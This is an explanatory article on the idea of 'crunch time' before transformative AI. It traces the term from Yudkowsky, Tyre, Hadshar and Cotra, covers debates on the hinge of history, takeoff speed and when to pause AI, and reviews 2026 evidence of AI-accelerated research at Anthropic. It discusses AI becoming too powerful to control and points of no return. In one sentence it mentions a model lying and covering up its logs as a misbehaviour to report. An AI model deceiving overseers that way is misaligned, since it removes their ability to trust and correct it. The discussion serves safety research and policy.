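# Crunch time: the idea of a short, decisive period before transformative AI

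## What "crunch time" means and where the phrase came from

Some writers on AI risk use "crunch time" to mean a short period, before or during the arrival of very powerful AI, when the decisions that shape the outcome come close together and people can still influence them. If such a period is coming, a month of safety research during it might achieve more than a year of it today, and much of today's work would be worth doing mainly as preparation. In ordinary English, the phrase means the tense stretch before a deadline. Since 2010, writers on AI have applied it to periods ranging from this whole century to the gap between finishing a model and putting it to use.

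### Terms and places

The deadline is usually the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some writers refer instead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any intellectual work a person can. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend for them.

AI R&D automation means that AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that could follow, as each generation of systems speeds up the making of the next. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it, and people disagree about how fast it will be and how to measure its speed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before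 it first doubles within a single year. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* lists "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the concepts that AI safety relies on too heavily, because they are unclear and have several competing definitions. The history of "crunch time" shows that it, too, is unclear and has competing definitions.

Most of that history took place on two websites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong is a forum about reasoning and AI that grew out of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The EA Forum is for discussion of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Authors often publish the same post on both.

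### The hour before the exam

In January 2010 Yudkowsky recorded video answers to questions from LessWrong readers. One reader had heard him say at a conference that people should do what needs doing, even if they would enjoy something else more or have a talent for it. At the same event, the investor Peter Thiel had said he wished string theorists would switch to AI or ageing. The reader asked whether Yudkowsky believed that the only legitimate occupations for an intelligent person were working directly on the coming of superhuman AI, or getting rich on Wall Street and giving nearly all the money to people who did. The reader also asked about Michelangelo, Beethoven and science fiction.

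Yudkowsky said yes, with a number of details added, and asked why the question should be limited to intelligent people. He said the entire human species was in crunch time, and compared it to "the hour before the final exam", when everyone tries to get as much studying done as possible. It might last a decade, thirty years, or however long it took, and was short only compared with human history. He thought it mattered because a future intergalactic civilisation depended on what people did now.

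He also admitted that very few people could live by this, and that he was not one of them. Someone might manage to feel the urgency for only an hour at a time. He still held doors open for old ladies, because he stopped working properly if his altruism was purely theoretical. He made a similar allowance for donors, saying that a banker who earned $500,000 and lived on $50,000 would probably do better to live on $100,000. The gift would shrink from $450,000 to $400,000, but more people would be likely to follow the example.

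He also did not think that just any extra effort would help. He thought civilisation spent "ludicrously" little on what he then called Friendly AI, roughly the problem of making AI safe and beneficial. But if the cause became a fad and drew billions of dollars, he expected the money to produce bad science, because few people can work well on a problem when they cannot quickly find out that they are wrong.

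### The last few years

Eli Tyre, a LessWrong contributor, gave the phrase a second meaning in March 2021. He started from a claim he sometimes heard, that most alignment work would happen in the final few years, or even months, before transformative AI. The reasoning was that nobody could easily tell so far in advance which alignment work was any good. Closer to the time, developers would have solved most of the hard capability problems, so researchers would know what the dangerous systems looked like and could test ideas on them directly.

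Tyre called this last stretch of a few months to a few years "final crunch time" and used "crunch time" for the whole century. In a post he labelled as brainstorming, he asked what would follow if the decisive work happened in that last stretch, without trying to prove that it would. People who made this claim usually concluded that present research was valuable because it moved the field forward for later researchers. Tyre thought that too narrow. If the claim was true, the job in 2021 was mostly to equip whoever would do the decisive work, and he listed ways to do so, from learning the relevant fields to finding out how much rest makes a researcher most productive.

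Tyre kept Yudkowsky's image of the exam but changed what it stood for. In Yudkowsky's 2010 version, alignment work was the studying, which people had to finish before the exam began. In Tyre's version, the final years are the exam, and most of the alignment work happens during them. Yudkowsky's version implies that people should try to solve the problem now, while Tyre's leaves more room for work that only helps somebody solve it faster later.

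Tyre came to regret his wording. When LessWrong readers later nominated the post for a book of essays, he commented that the one sentence defining the term had not stuck with them. They dropped the word "final", and so lost Yudkowsky's point that crunch time was already under way. He considered retitling the post around the "AI endgame", but "endgame" suggested the last moves of a grand strategy against other players. He thought "crunch time" was closer to the truth because it suggested people frantically trying to understand events and hack together something passable. He also wondered whether it was too late to change a term that people had already picked up. One reader replied that the phrasing was fine, because if 2010 was crunch time, then final crunch time had now begun.

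"Endgame" is sometimes used too. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used it when dividing the impact of a career into what might come in the "midgame" and what might come at the end. But the shortened phrase became more common. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a LessWrong post, reports a saying that most of the relevant safety work will happen "at crunch time" and that most present work is marginal. This is the claim Tyre examined, without his adjective. The post says there is some logic to the saying, since AI may come to do most alignment research, but also suggests that people who repeat it may just be short of ideas.

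### A peak in a distribution of decisions

Neither Yudkowsky nor Tyre said how to tell a crunch time from any other busy period. Rose Hadshar supplied a general definition in *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (20 January 2023). She considers all the decisions that affect how transformative AI turns out. People should care more about a decision the more it matters and the easier it is to influence. A simple way to weight a decision is to multiply its importance by how easy it is to influence. A past decision then has a weight of zero, however important it was, because nobody can influence it any longer.

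The next step is to lay the weighted decisions out along a timeline. Nobody knows whether they will come early or late, be many or few, or be spread evenly or bunched together. The timeline may also end suddenly, for instance if an AI takeover leaves people with no decisions to make. On this account, crunch time is a particularly dense stretch of the timeline, and there may not be one.

Hadshar gave no examples of such decisions, but a commenter listed several, including OpenAI's public release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the choice of what to reward a model for during training, whether to publish a model's code, the drafting of laws, and what a company does when its AI behaves badly. Some of these decisions are made by a single engineer and others by a legislature. How much someone can influence them depends on who they are, so the same timeline can look quite different to a civil servant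 and to a researcher at an AI company.

Hadshar saw three uses for the concept:

- It can serve as a signal to change how one works, from building up a better position for later to seeking direct effects now. She cites with approval an earlier post that made this switch the definition of crunch time.
- It compresses information. "Crunch time has begun" can stand for the judgement that some fifteen things have probably happened and that fifty others will probably follow soon.
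- It can help many people to coordinate, which in some scenarios would matter a great deal.

A post on the EA Forum in early 2025 used the phrase in the first of these ways. Its author thought there was a good chance that crunch time was starting, citing shorter forecasts for AGI, new reasoning models, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the scale of spending on data centres. The author advised readers to heavily discount any plan that would take several years to produce results.

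Most of Hadshar's post, though, is about how the concept could mislead. The term covers situations that have little in common and may call for separate thinking. A crunch time could last a day or five years, and it could involve a single choice by one actor or thousands of choices by thousands of people.

There may also be no single peak in influence. The most important decisions may already have been made. Influence could decline gradually as humanity loses power, or it could peak several times. People in government and people in AI companies might have the most influence at different times. "Crunch time" would then make sense only within one field, with one crunch time for AI policy staff in Washington, for example, and another for researchers on a particular safety agenda.

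The peak might also come without anyone recognising it. If someone's estimate of the probability that crunch time has begun jumps from 5% to 65%, they have a reason to act. If it hovers at 48% for years, no such moment comes, and Hadshar argues that it then hardly matters to that person whether the peak is real. AI companies may keep the decisive facts private, and incentives may distort what people believe. Knowledge may also be uneven, and a crunch time known to one company differs from one known to 5% of the educated public or to most of the world.

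These doubts count far more against Tyre's sense of the phrase than against Yudkowsky's. People should save effort for the last two years only if there is a sharp peak and some way to see it coming, whereas this century could be crucial compared with all of history without any sharp peak within it.

### Narrower definitions

Later writers mostly tied the term to an event in AI development. *Slowing AI*, a LessWrong post on delaying dangerous AI, puts crunch time shortly before developers deploy "critical models", which are dangerous enough that someone must align them before deployment. It says time in this period is, roughly speaking, more valuable than time before it, though this depends on what one wants the time for.

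Another LessWrong post defines "early crunch time" even more narrowly, as the period from when a company finishes training its first ASL-4 model until it deploys the model for its own staff to use. ASL-4 is a level on a scale of AI danger, and the post uses it to mean AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe if its makers were careless. The author expects 90% of the "actual" safety work to happen in this period. Delay would cost perhaps a billion dollars of revenue a day, and few safety researchers would be available, so saving them a few days or even hours could justify months of practice beforehand.

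A commenter objected that the gap may never exist. A company might keep adding and swapping parts in a system of several models and tools, and notice only long afterwards that the whole system had become dangerous. The definition does depend on being able to identify a single model and a single decision to deploy it.

Ajeya Cotra instead ties the term to the pace of research. Cotra directed grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, and later joined METR, which evaluates AI systems. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, recorded on 20 October 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, she described a period in which AI greatly speeds up AI research but is not yet too powerful to control. She thinks it might last about 12 months on the default path. In "early crunch time", the scarce resource is the hours of a few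 human researchers, while Cotra expects AI systems to do a great deal of useful work and worries that companies will spend nearly all of it on making AI more capable. Whether the period would be usable depends on several conditions, including enough warning and AI that is good at more than AI research.

Cotra also plays down the boundary, telling Wiblin that crunch time "isn't 100% a special thing" and that nobody should wait for it before acting. She just predicts that many tasks will become easier to automate at that point. The label is still associated with her version, and in April 2026 a second podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, reissued the interview as *It's Crunch Time*.

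The related idea of a "point of no return" defines when the period ends but not when it begins. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day could come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, though AI is still weak at everything except persuasion. In that case, the chance to act would be gone before Cotra's period started. Kokotajlo allows that influence might fade over several years, and might have begun to fade already. One critic thought he should have started from that gradual loss and treated the single date as a rough approximation.

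| Sense | Length | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crunch time (Yudkowsky, 2010) | A decade, thirty years or more | Already under way in 2010 | The "final exam": the arrival of AI that settles humanity's future |
| Final crunch time (Tyre, 2021) | A few months to a few years | Developers have solved most of the hard capability problems | Transformative AI arrives |
| Peak of decisions (Hadshar) | Anything from a day to several years | Important decisions that people can influence begin to bunch together | Such decisions thin out or stop |
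| Time before critical models (*Slowing AI*) | Short, with no figure given | The deployment of critical models is near | Developers deploy them |
| Early crunch time | Short enough for days and hours to count | A company trains its first model capable of catastrophe | The company deploys it internally |
| AI-accelerated research (Cotra, in 80,000 Hours) | About 12 months by default | AI greatly speeds up AI research | AI becomes too powerful to control |
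| Point of no return (Kokotajlo) | One date, or a fading over years | No starting point | People can no longer reduce the risk significantly |

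## Why effort might be worth more in a short late period

Saving effort for crunch time makes sense only if an hour of work will be worth more then than now. Philosophers have debated the same comparison over a much longer timescale, asking whether the present is the most important time there will ever be. Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and the claim is still known by that phrase. Many of the arguments also apply to a period of years rather than centuries, but some then support the opposite conclusion.

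### The hinge of history

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, defined what makes one time more influential than another in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). A time is more influential if you would rather give a unit of resources to someone living then, assuming the recipient cares above all about the very long-run future and must spend the resources directly rather than invest them. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he defined "influentialness" as the expected good that a person can do by directly spending a unit of resources at a given time. Under both definitions, influence depends partly on what people know, so a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, did not live at an influential time.

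MacAskill chose this definition because it bears on whether to give now or later. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Someone who cares about the next billion years should therefore spend that money now only if today's opportunities are exceptionally good.

People who think effort matters unusually much now usually hold one of two views. On the "time of perils" view, the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will fall if humanity survives the next few centuries. On the "value lock-in" view, a technology, most likely AI, will soon let whoever controls it permanently fix the values that govern the future.

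MacAskill's main objection was that either view would make the present an extraordinary coincidence. He took a trillion years, about when the last stars will form, as a rough limit on civilisation's lifespan. A 0.01% chance of lasting that long is enough to make its expected future at least a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a 1 in a million chance, or 1 in 100,000 if only the first tenth are candidates.

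Evidence that this century is the hinge would have to overcome a prior of 1 in 100,000. Suppose the real hinge would certainly show signs of being one, and one in a hundred other centuries would show equally convincing signs. The Reformation and the world wars, for example, might have looked decisive to people living through them. Seeing such signs would then raise the odds by a factor of 100, to about 1 in 1,000. MacAskill put his own credence between 0.1% and 1%, and said the range felt made-up and very unstable.

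MacAskill also argued from past experience. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms and could not have guessed how to improve the distant future. That person would have done better to pass resources on to us. MacAskill thinks the same is true, though less clearly, of people in 1920 or 1970, since scientists worked out the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s. If knowledge keeps growing, people after us will use resources better than we can, so we should pass ours on too.

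### Replies to MacAskill

The philosopher Toby Ord replied under the 2019 post that its conclusion depended mostly on the choice of prior, the probability assigned before looking at the evidence. Extinction and value lock-in can each happen only once, and an early occurrence rules out a later one, so earlier centuries should get more weight. Ord illustrated this with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a pivotal event this century is about 1 in 2,000. But Ord would measure history in human lives, and about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. That raises the chance to 5%, or to 2.5% on a variant of the rule that he prefers. Ordinary evidence could then raise it above 10%.

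MacAskill answered that the rule gives absurd results in other cases. For example, the first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. Ord said he would not use the rule when the total population is known and one person's strength does not prevent another's. He also thought MacAskill's prior was too strong, because it left almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, even after taking the evidence into account. They agreed that earlier times deserve more weight but disagreed about how much, and there are no data to settle the question.

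Andreas Mogensen of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute found a different fault in MacAskill's later paper, which assesses the claim that we are among the most influential people out of a truly astronomical number who will ever live. Mogensen (2022) points out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that this claim assumes humanity survives. If we knew the claim to be true, reducing the risk of extinction this century would not be urgent at all, even though Parfit had that urgency in mind.

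The assumption also has a large effect on the probability. With a trillion trillion people to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. But if there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, that case alone adds about 1 in 77,000 to the average. This is still small, so Mogensen's correction does not make the hinge claim likely, but it raises the probability enough that evidence could make the claim credible.

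Mogensen also doubts the argument from past experience, because the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending. Even if direct spending does more good in each century than in the last, investment may have improved just as quickly, in which case the trend gives no reason to wait.

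The philosopher David Thorstad showed in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) that a higher risk of extinction does not necessarily make safety work more valuable. Suppose every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk of extinction. The expected future is worth four centuries if that risk is 20%, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth reduces the chance of extinction more when the risk is 20%, but the future it protects is worth less, because humanity will probably die out soon afterwards anyway. The two effects cancel exactly, so the cut is worth a tenth of a century in both cases.

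The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1% per century, 16 if it is 0.1%, and 160 if it is 0.01%. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century at any of these later risk levels. Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far, because later technology may be even more dangerous. He does not address the argument most relevant to crunch time, that advanced AI could itself end the danger by managing the other risks. People who want to justify safety work by its effect on the distant future need that argument or a similar one.

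MacAskill has since changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people who reasoned from underlying mechanisms had predicted COVID-19, solar power and AI progress better than people who expected broad trends to continue. He had tested this only informally, and noted that expert forecasters did not share many of his new views. He also said the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny fraction of the economy to a large one. This can happen only once, so progress towards AGI should be unusually fast while it lasts. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could then bring a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in quick succession.

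### From centuries to years

None of this shows whether there will be a crunch time, since a decisive century need not contain a decisive year. A period can also be the best remaining chance to act without being the most influential time ever. Mogensen points out that people deciding whether to spend or wait need only compare the present with the future, because nobody can send resources to the past.

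The low prior is a weak objection on this smaller scale. Someone choosing among the next twenty years has twenty candidates rather than a million, and if each is equally likely to be the best, there is a 19 in 20 chance that the best one is still to come. The claim that some later stretch is *much* better than today does need evidence, and it would be true if Hadshar's weighted decisions bunch together.

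Over years rather than centuries, MacAskill's argument that later people know more is close to the claim Tyre examined in 2021, and it gives a reason to expect a short late period when effort is worth more. The argument for waiting while investments grow has almost no force, because ten years at 5% adds only about 63%. Waiting also has a limit that it lacks over centuries, because savings are worth little after Kokotajlo's point of no return.

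### Which work to do early

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group, Ord asked when an hour of labour does most to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of something equally permanent.

One reason to wait is that people see distant threats poorly, which Ord called nearsightedness, so later work can be better targeted. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, only to learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

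Ord set four considerations against it:

- Course setting means finding out whether the whole effort is heading the right way. A correction helps more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and political influence. People who gain these early have longer to use them.
- Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thought an early hour spent on recruiting people to the cause could well produce a hundred later hours, until the people who were easiest to reach had joined.
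- Serial depth is the number of steps that must come one after another. Builders cannot put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth.

He therefore recommended building general resources and course setting first, and working directly on particular risks later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that growth or course setting could produce ten times as much value. These were rough guesses, not based on data. He also allowed for some early research to learn whether a risk was credible, to win academic respect, or to give a young movement something concrete to show.

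Ord based his advice on a now-dated survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading researchers. Those dates were then 25 to 35 years away. In the 2025 interview, MacAskill took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. On that timeline, Ord's reasoning favours direct work much more strongly, because the threat is easier to see and new recruits have less time to contribute enough to justify the effort of finding them. In 2026, an EA Forum curator brought the essay back to ask whether the movement should have spent more of the intervening decade building money, influence and general expertise.

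### When extra people cannot help

Ord was least sure about serial depth. The business examples he knew suggested that work would need a head start of a couple of years at most. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks alignment may need a much longer one, and made up a simple case to show what would follow if it did.

Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chunks that researchers can work on in parallel, but each chunk takes 25 years no matter how many people work on it, because every step depends on the one before.

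If AGI is 26 years away and work on all four chunks begins today, they finish with a year to spare. If something brings AGI forward by two years, it arrives when every chunk still has a year to go. Completing all 900 person-years of the other work in exchange would not help, and neither would adding a thousand researchers, because they would have to wait for the same unfinished steps. Soares used this example to argue against people who justify research that speeds up AI by saying that it helps alignment more. Their research may advance work that many people could do in parallel later, while reducing the time left for work that extra people can't speed up.

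The case also shows why late work is not always better. Someone who saved all their effort for the last five years would have plenty of time for the 900 person-years of work but could not complete the 100.

The case shows only that such a situation is possible, since Soares chose the 25 years himself. He expects theoretical work to be serial because fields often have to replace their basic concepts, sometimes by training a new generation. Many people can work at once on studying how existing models behave. One critic replied that engineering speeds up greatly in wartime, when countries assign many people to it. The response was that many people can help once they know what to build, and that alignment researchers do not know this yet.

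Another doubt is that AI might speed up the research itself. If it could do a century's research in a decade, research that takes people 25 years might take two and a half. The speedup would apply only to steps that AI could carry out reliably, without waiting for slow experiments or for people to understand the results.

### Where a delay does most good

The value of late work also affects when to slow AI down. In *Slowing AI*, Zach Stein-Perlman described what might be different shortly before transformative AI. More powerful models would help with safety research, and governments and companies would probably take the risk more seriously. Companies could also pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe as well as capable, which they cannot do before the system exists.

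Some of the differences make late effort less valuable. More people would be trying to influence events, so each could change less, and the world might be moving too fast to follow. Many of the advantages also depend on people realising that transformative AI is near. Stein-Perlman therefore left open how much more valuable late time is, even for a particular goal.

He thought that slowing AI now would mostly not prevent people from slowing it later, because a policy that works today makes a similar one more likely in future. The exception is a leading company's head start, which it can use only once. A company that is nine months ahead can stop for nine months of safety work without being overtaken, but if it does so today, it will have no lead left when it builds something dangerous.

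How AI is slowed therefore matters. A temporary ban on training runs above a certain size would hold back the leaders while others caught up. More expensive computing power would slow everyone about equally, and limits on the spread of ideas would mostly slow the followers. A comment on the post *More researchers should backchain from "how do I make AGI timelines longer"* makes the same distinction between "end time" and "pre-end time". Slowing AI now may add pre-end time but reduce end time, which is more valuable, whereas setting up standards and coordination for the final period adds end time.

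More time in the late period is not always good. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues that the same effort gradually achieves more as dangerous capabilities approach, but that staying close to them gives thieves longer to steal a model and other developers longer to catch up. A pause without useful work could leave everyone worse off.

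In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how long it would be worth delaying superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, to make it safer. He considered only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease, so delay could mean the deaths of many people it would have saved.

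Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready to become AGI, because researchers can then test that system and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 5% a year for the five years before that point, 70% a year for about four months after it, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year from then on. At these rates, the five years of earlier work remove about 23% of the risk, and the first 1.3 years of a pause at that point remove about 48% of what remains.

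Bostrom finds that the best pause in this scenario is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If people could also choose how fast to reach AGI, they would do best at either level of risk to reach it immediately instead of after five years, and then pause for 1.3 years.

He assumed the windfall, so the calculation shows what would follow from one but is not evidence that it will come. The advice to hurry beforehand also depends on whose interests count. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk. But the reason to pause late rather than early is that safety work goes faster later, which would matter regardless of whose interests count.

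Bostrom also warns that a pause may come too early, leading people to decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Progress in chips and algorithms might continue during the pause and cause a sudden jump afterwards. A late pause is also risky, because systems just short of AGI might already help people make new weapons. In his model, higher death rates in this period make the best pause shorter.

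The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that includes Kokotajlo and Larsen, wants a far longer delay. In July 2026 it proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Kokotajlo argued that this would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. Spreading power would tend to shrink the leader's head start, so the plan could not rely on one company stopping voluntarily near the end. A longer delay would help more than Bostrom's pause with research that takes many successive steps, because such research might barely get started in 1.3 years.

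## How long the period would last and whether anyone would know it had begun

How much time people would have without a deliberate delay depends on takeoff speed, which writers on AI have argued about for nearly two decades. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself could go from modest ability to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours, inside a single project. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that firms would sell to and copy from one another, so no project would get far ahead.

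If Yudkowsky was right, nobody would have time to study the dangerous systems once they existed, so researchers had to finish the safety work beforehand. On Hanson's view, people would have years to adapt, but perhaps no one period would matter far more than the others.

In 2018 Christiano argued for something in between. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already changes it a great deal. His "slow" takeoff is slow only next to Yudkowsky's, since output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. Such a takeoff would leave a few years in which AI could help with safety research and everybody could see that something had changed. Cotra's version of crunch time depends on a takeoff gradual enough for this, though it could be much faster than Christiano's.

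### A rough formula

The length of the period depends on how much automation speeds up AI progress. Suppose that, at the old pace, it would take *Y* years to get from automated AI research to AI that nobody can control. If automation makes progress *m* times faster, the period lasts *Y*/*m* years. For example, if it would take ten years at the old pace and automation makes progress ten times faster, the period lasts one year.

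People could lengthen the period by moving some of the AI labour to other work. If they move a share *f* of it, and progress is proportional to the labour that remains, the period lasts *Y*/(*m*(1 − *f*)) years. In the example, moving half the labour gives two years. Moving 90% gives ten years, because AI would then improve at its old pace. Nine times the old research effort would go to the other work.

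Progress is probably not proportional to labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress then varies with the square root of labour, and moving labour away buys much less time:

| Share of AI labour moved | Length if progress is proportional to labour | Length if labour and experiments matter equally |
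|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1 year |
| Half | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| 90% | 10 years | 3.2 years |

Moving the same share of the computing power for experiments would restore the longer figures. The pace would also change during the period. Better AI speeds up research further, which shortens the period, but researchers make the easiest discoveries first, which lengthens it. Nobody knows *Y*.

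### When the period would be usable

In the October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra guessed that once AI had almost fully automated AI research, the progress people expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might arrive in a year or two, or even six months. She thought people could use that time only if AI became very helpful to safety research before it became uncontrollable, if they noticed the period coming, and if it lasted at least six months to a year without any drastic slowdown.

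Those conditions fail if AI crosses some threshold of generality and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks. People probably would not notice in time. They also fail if AI gets very good at AI research and nothing else. For instance, it might only be able to make its successors learn from less data. Everyone could then see that six months remained, but have no AI that could help with anything they needed.

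Wiblin objected that such a narrow system is not very dangerous in itself, because it cannot take over or invent other technologies. Cotra replied that it might still stumble on a design that quickly becomes dangerous, much as a search program can find a good answer without understanding the wider world. In that case, the long warning would still end in a sudden jump.

She thought the risk of lopsided abilities was real, since AI learns fastest where success is quick to check, as in programming. Much safety research resembles the machine learning work that AI already does well, but moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design do not. However, an AI good at AI research could work on filling the gaps in its own abilities.

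### Signs of the start

AI companies might be the first to see AI speeding up their research, and might not tell anyone. Cotra wanted them to publish several kinds of evidence, including benchmark scores. They already released scores with each new product, but a company could keep its best model for internal use, so she preferred that they publish their highest internal scores every three months. She did not think benchmarks alone would prompt anyone to issue a warning, because models soon reach the top score on each test and researchers then write a harder one.

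A better sign would be how far companies let AI work without people. Cotra suggested tracking the share of changes to a company's code that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Human approval limits the speed of research, so a very fast takeoff would require companies to hand review and management to AI too. She also asked for staff surveys, the results of internal trials, and reports of serious misbehaviour, such as a model lying about something important and covering up the logs. The clearest sign would be a company making discoveries faster than before, but that sign would come late.

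Companies have reasons to keep that last figure private, since rivals will try to copy them if it is high and investors may lose confidence if it is low. Wiblin suggested that companies give the data confidentially to a government agency. Cotra thought this better than nothing but much worse than publication, because nobody yet knows which indicators matter, and an agency with ten or even fifty people might struggle to interpret them, let alone persuade others to act. She compared sounding the alarm to the public argument over COVID, in which many outside experts had to look at the evidence for themselves. She argued that governments in Washington, London or Brussels could not justify costly decisions on the basis of rumours from San Francisco parties.

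New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 provide some of what Cotra wanted. She described both as mainly about transparency, with whistleblower protection as an important part. She thought campaigners should fight only for the few items on her list that would best show whether an intelligence explosion had started.

In 2026 companies volunteered some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. In September the company said that Claude, its family of AI models, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

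Estimates of how much faster AI makes people work are harder to trust. Cotra mentioned a randomised trial by METR in which AI slowed software developers down. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, though METR had tentative reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. Anthropic reported merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that researchers' output had more than doubled if the code was as good and as concise as before, but some of his colleagues disagreed.

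In April, a researcher wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fourfold productivity gain from Anthropic's Mythos model was very unlikely. Such a gain would make AI as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published far more direct evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method in detail. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.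 They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

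METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

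Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and capabilities. That check would have helped show whether Anthropic was using the period as Cotra hoped. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backed a call for Congress to subpoena the evidence. He also noted that scores from unreleased models had strengthened the case for an acceleration, which supports Cotra's request for internal scores.

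Anthropic's safety policy set its own mark for the start, "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put its central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

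By November, Anthropic was saying in the filing for its stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted parts, thought Anthropic had already met it. The company and a close outside observer disagreed about this even though they had a numerical definition agreed in advance.

### From faster progress to a deadline

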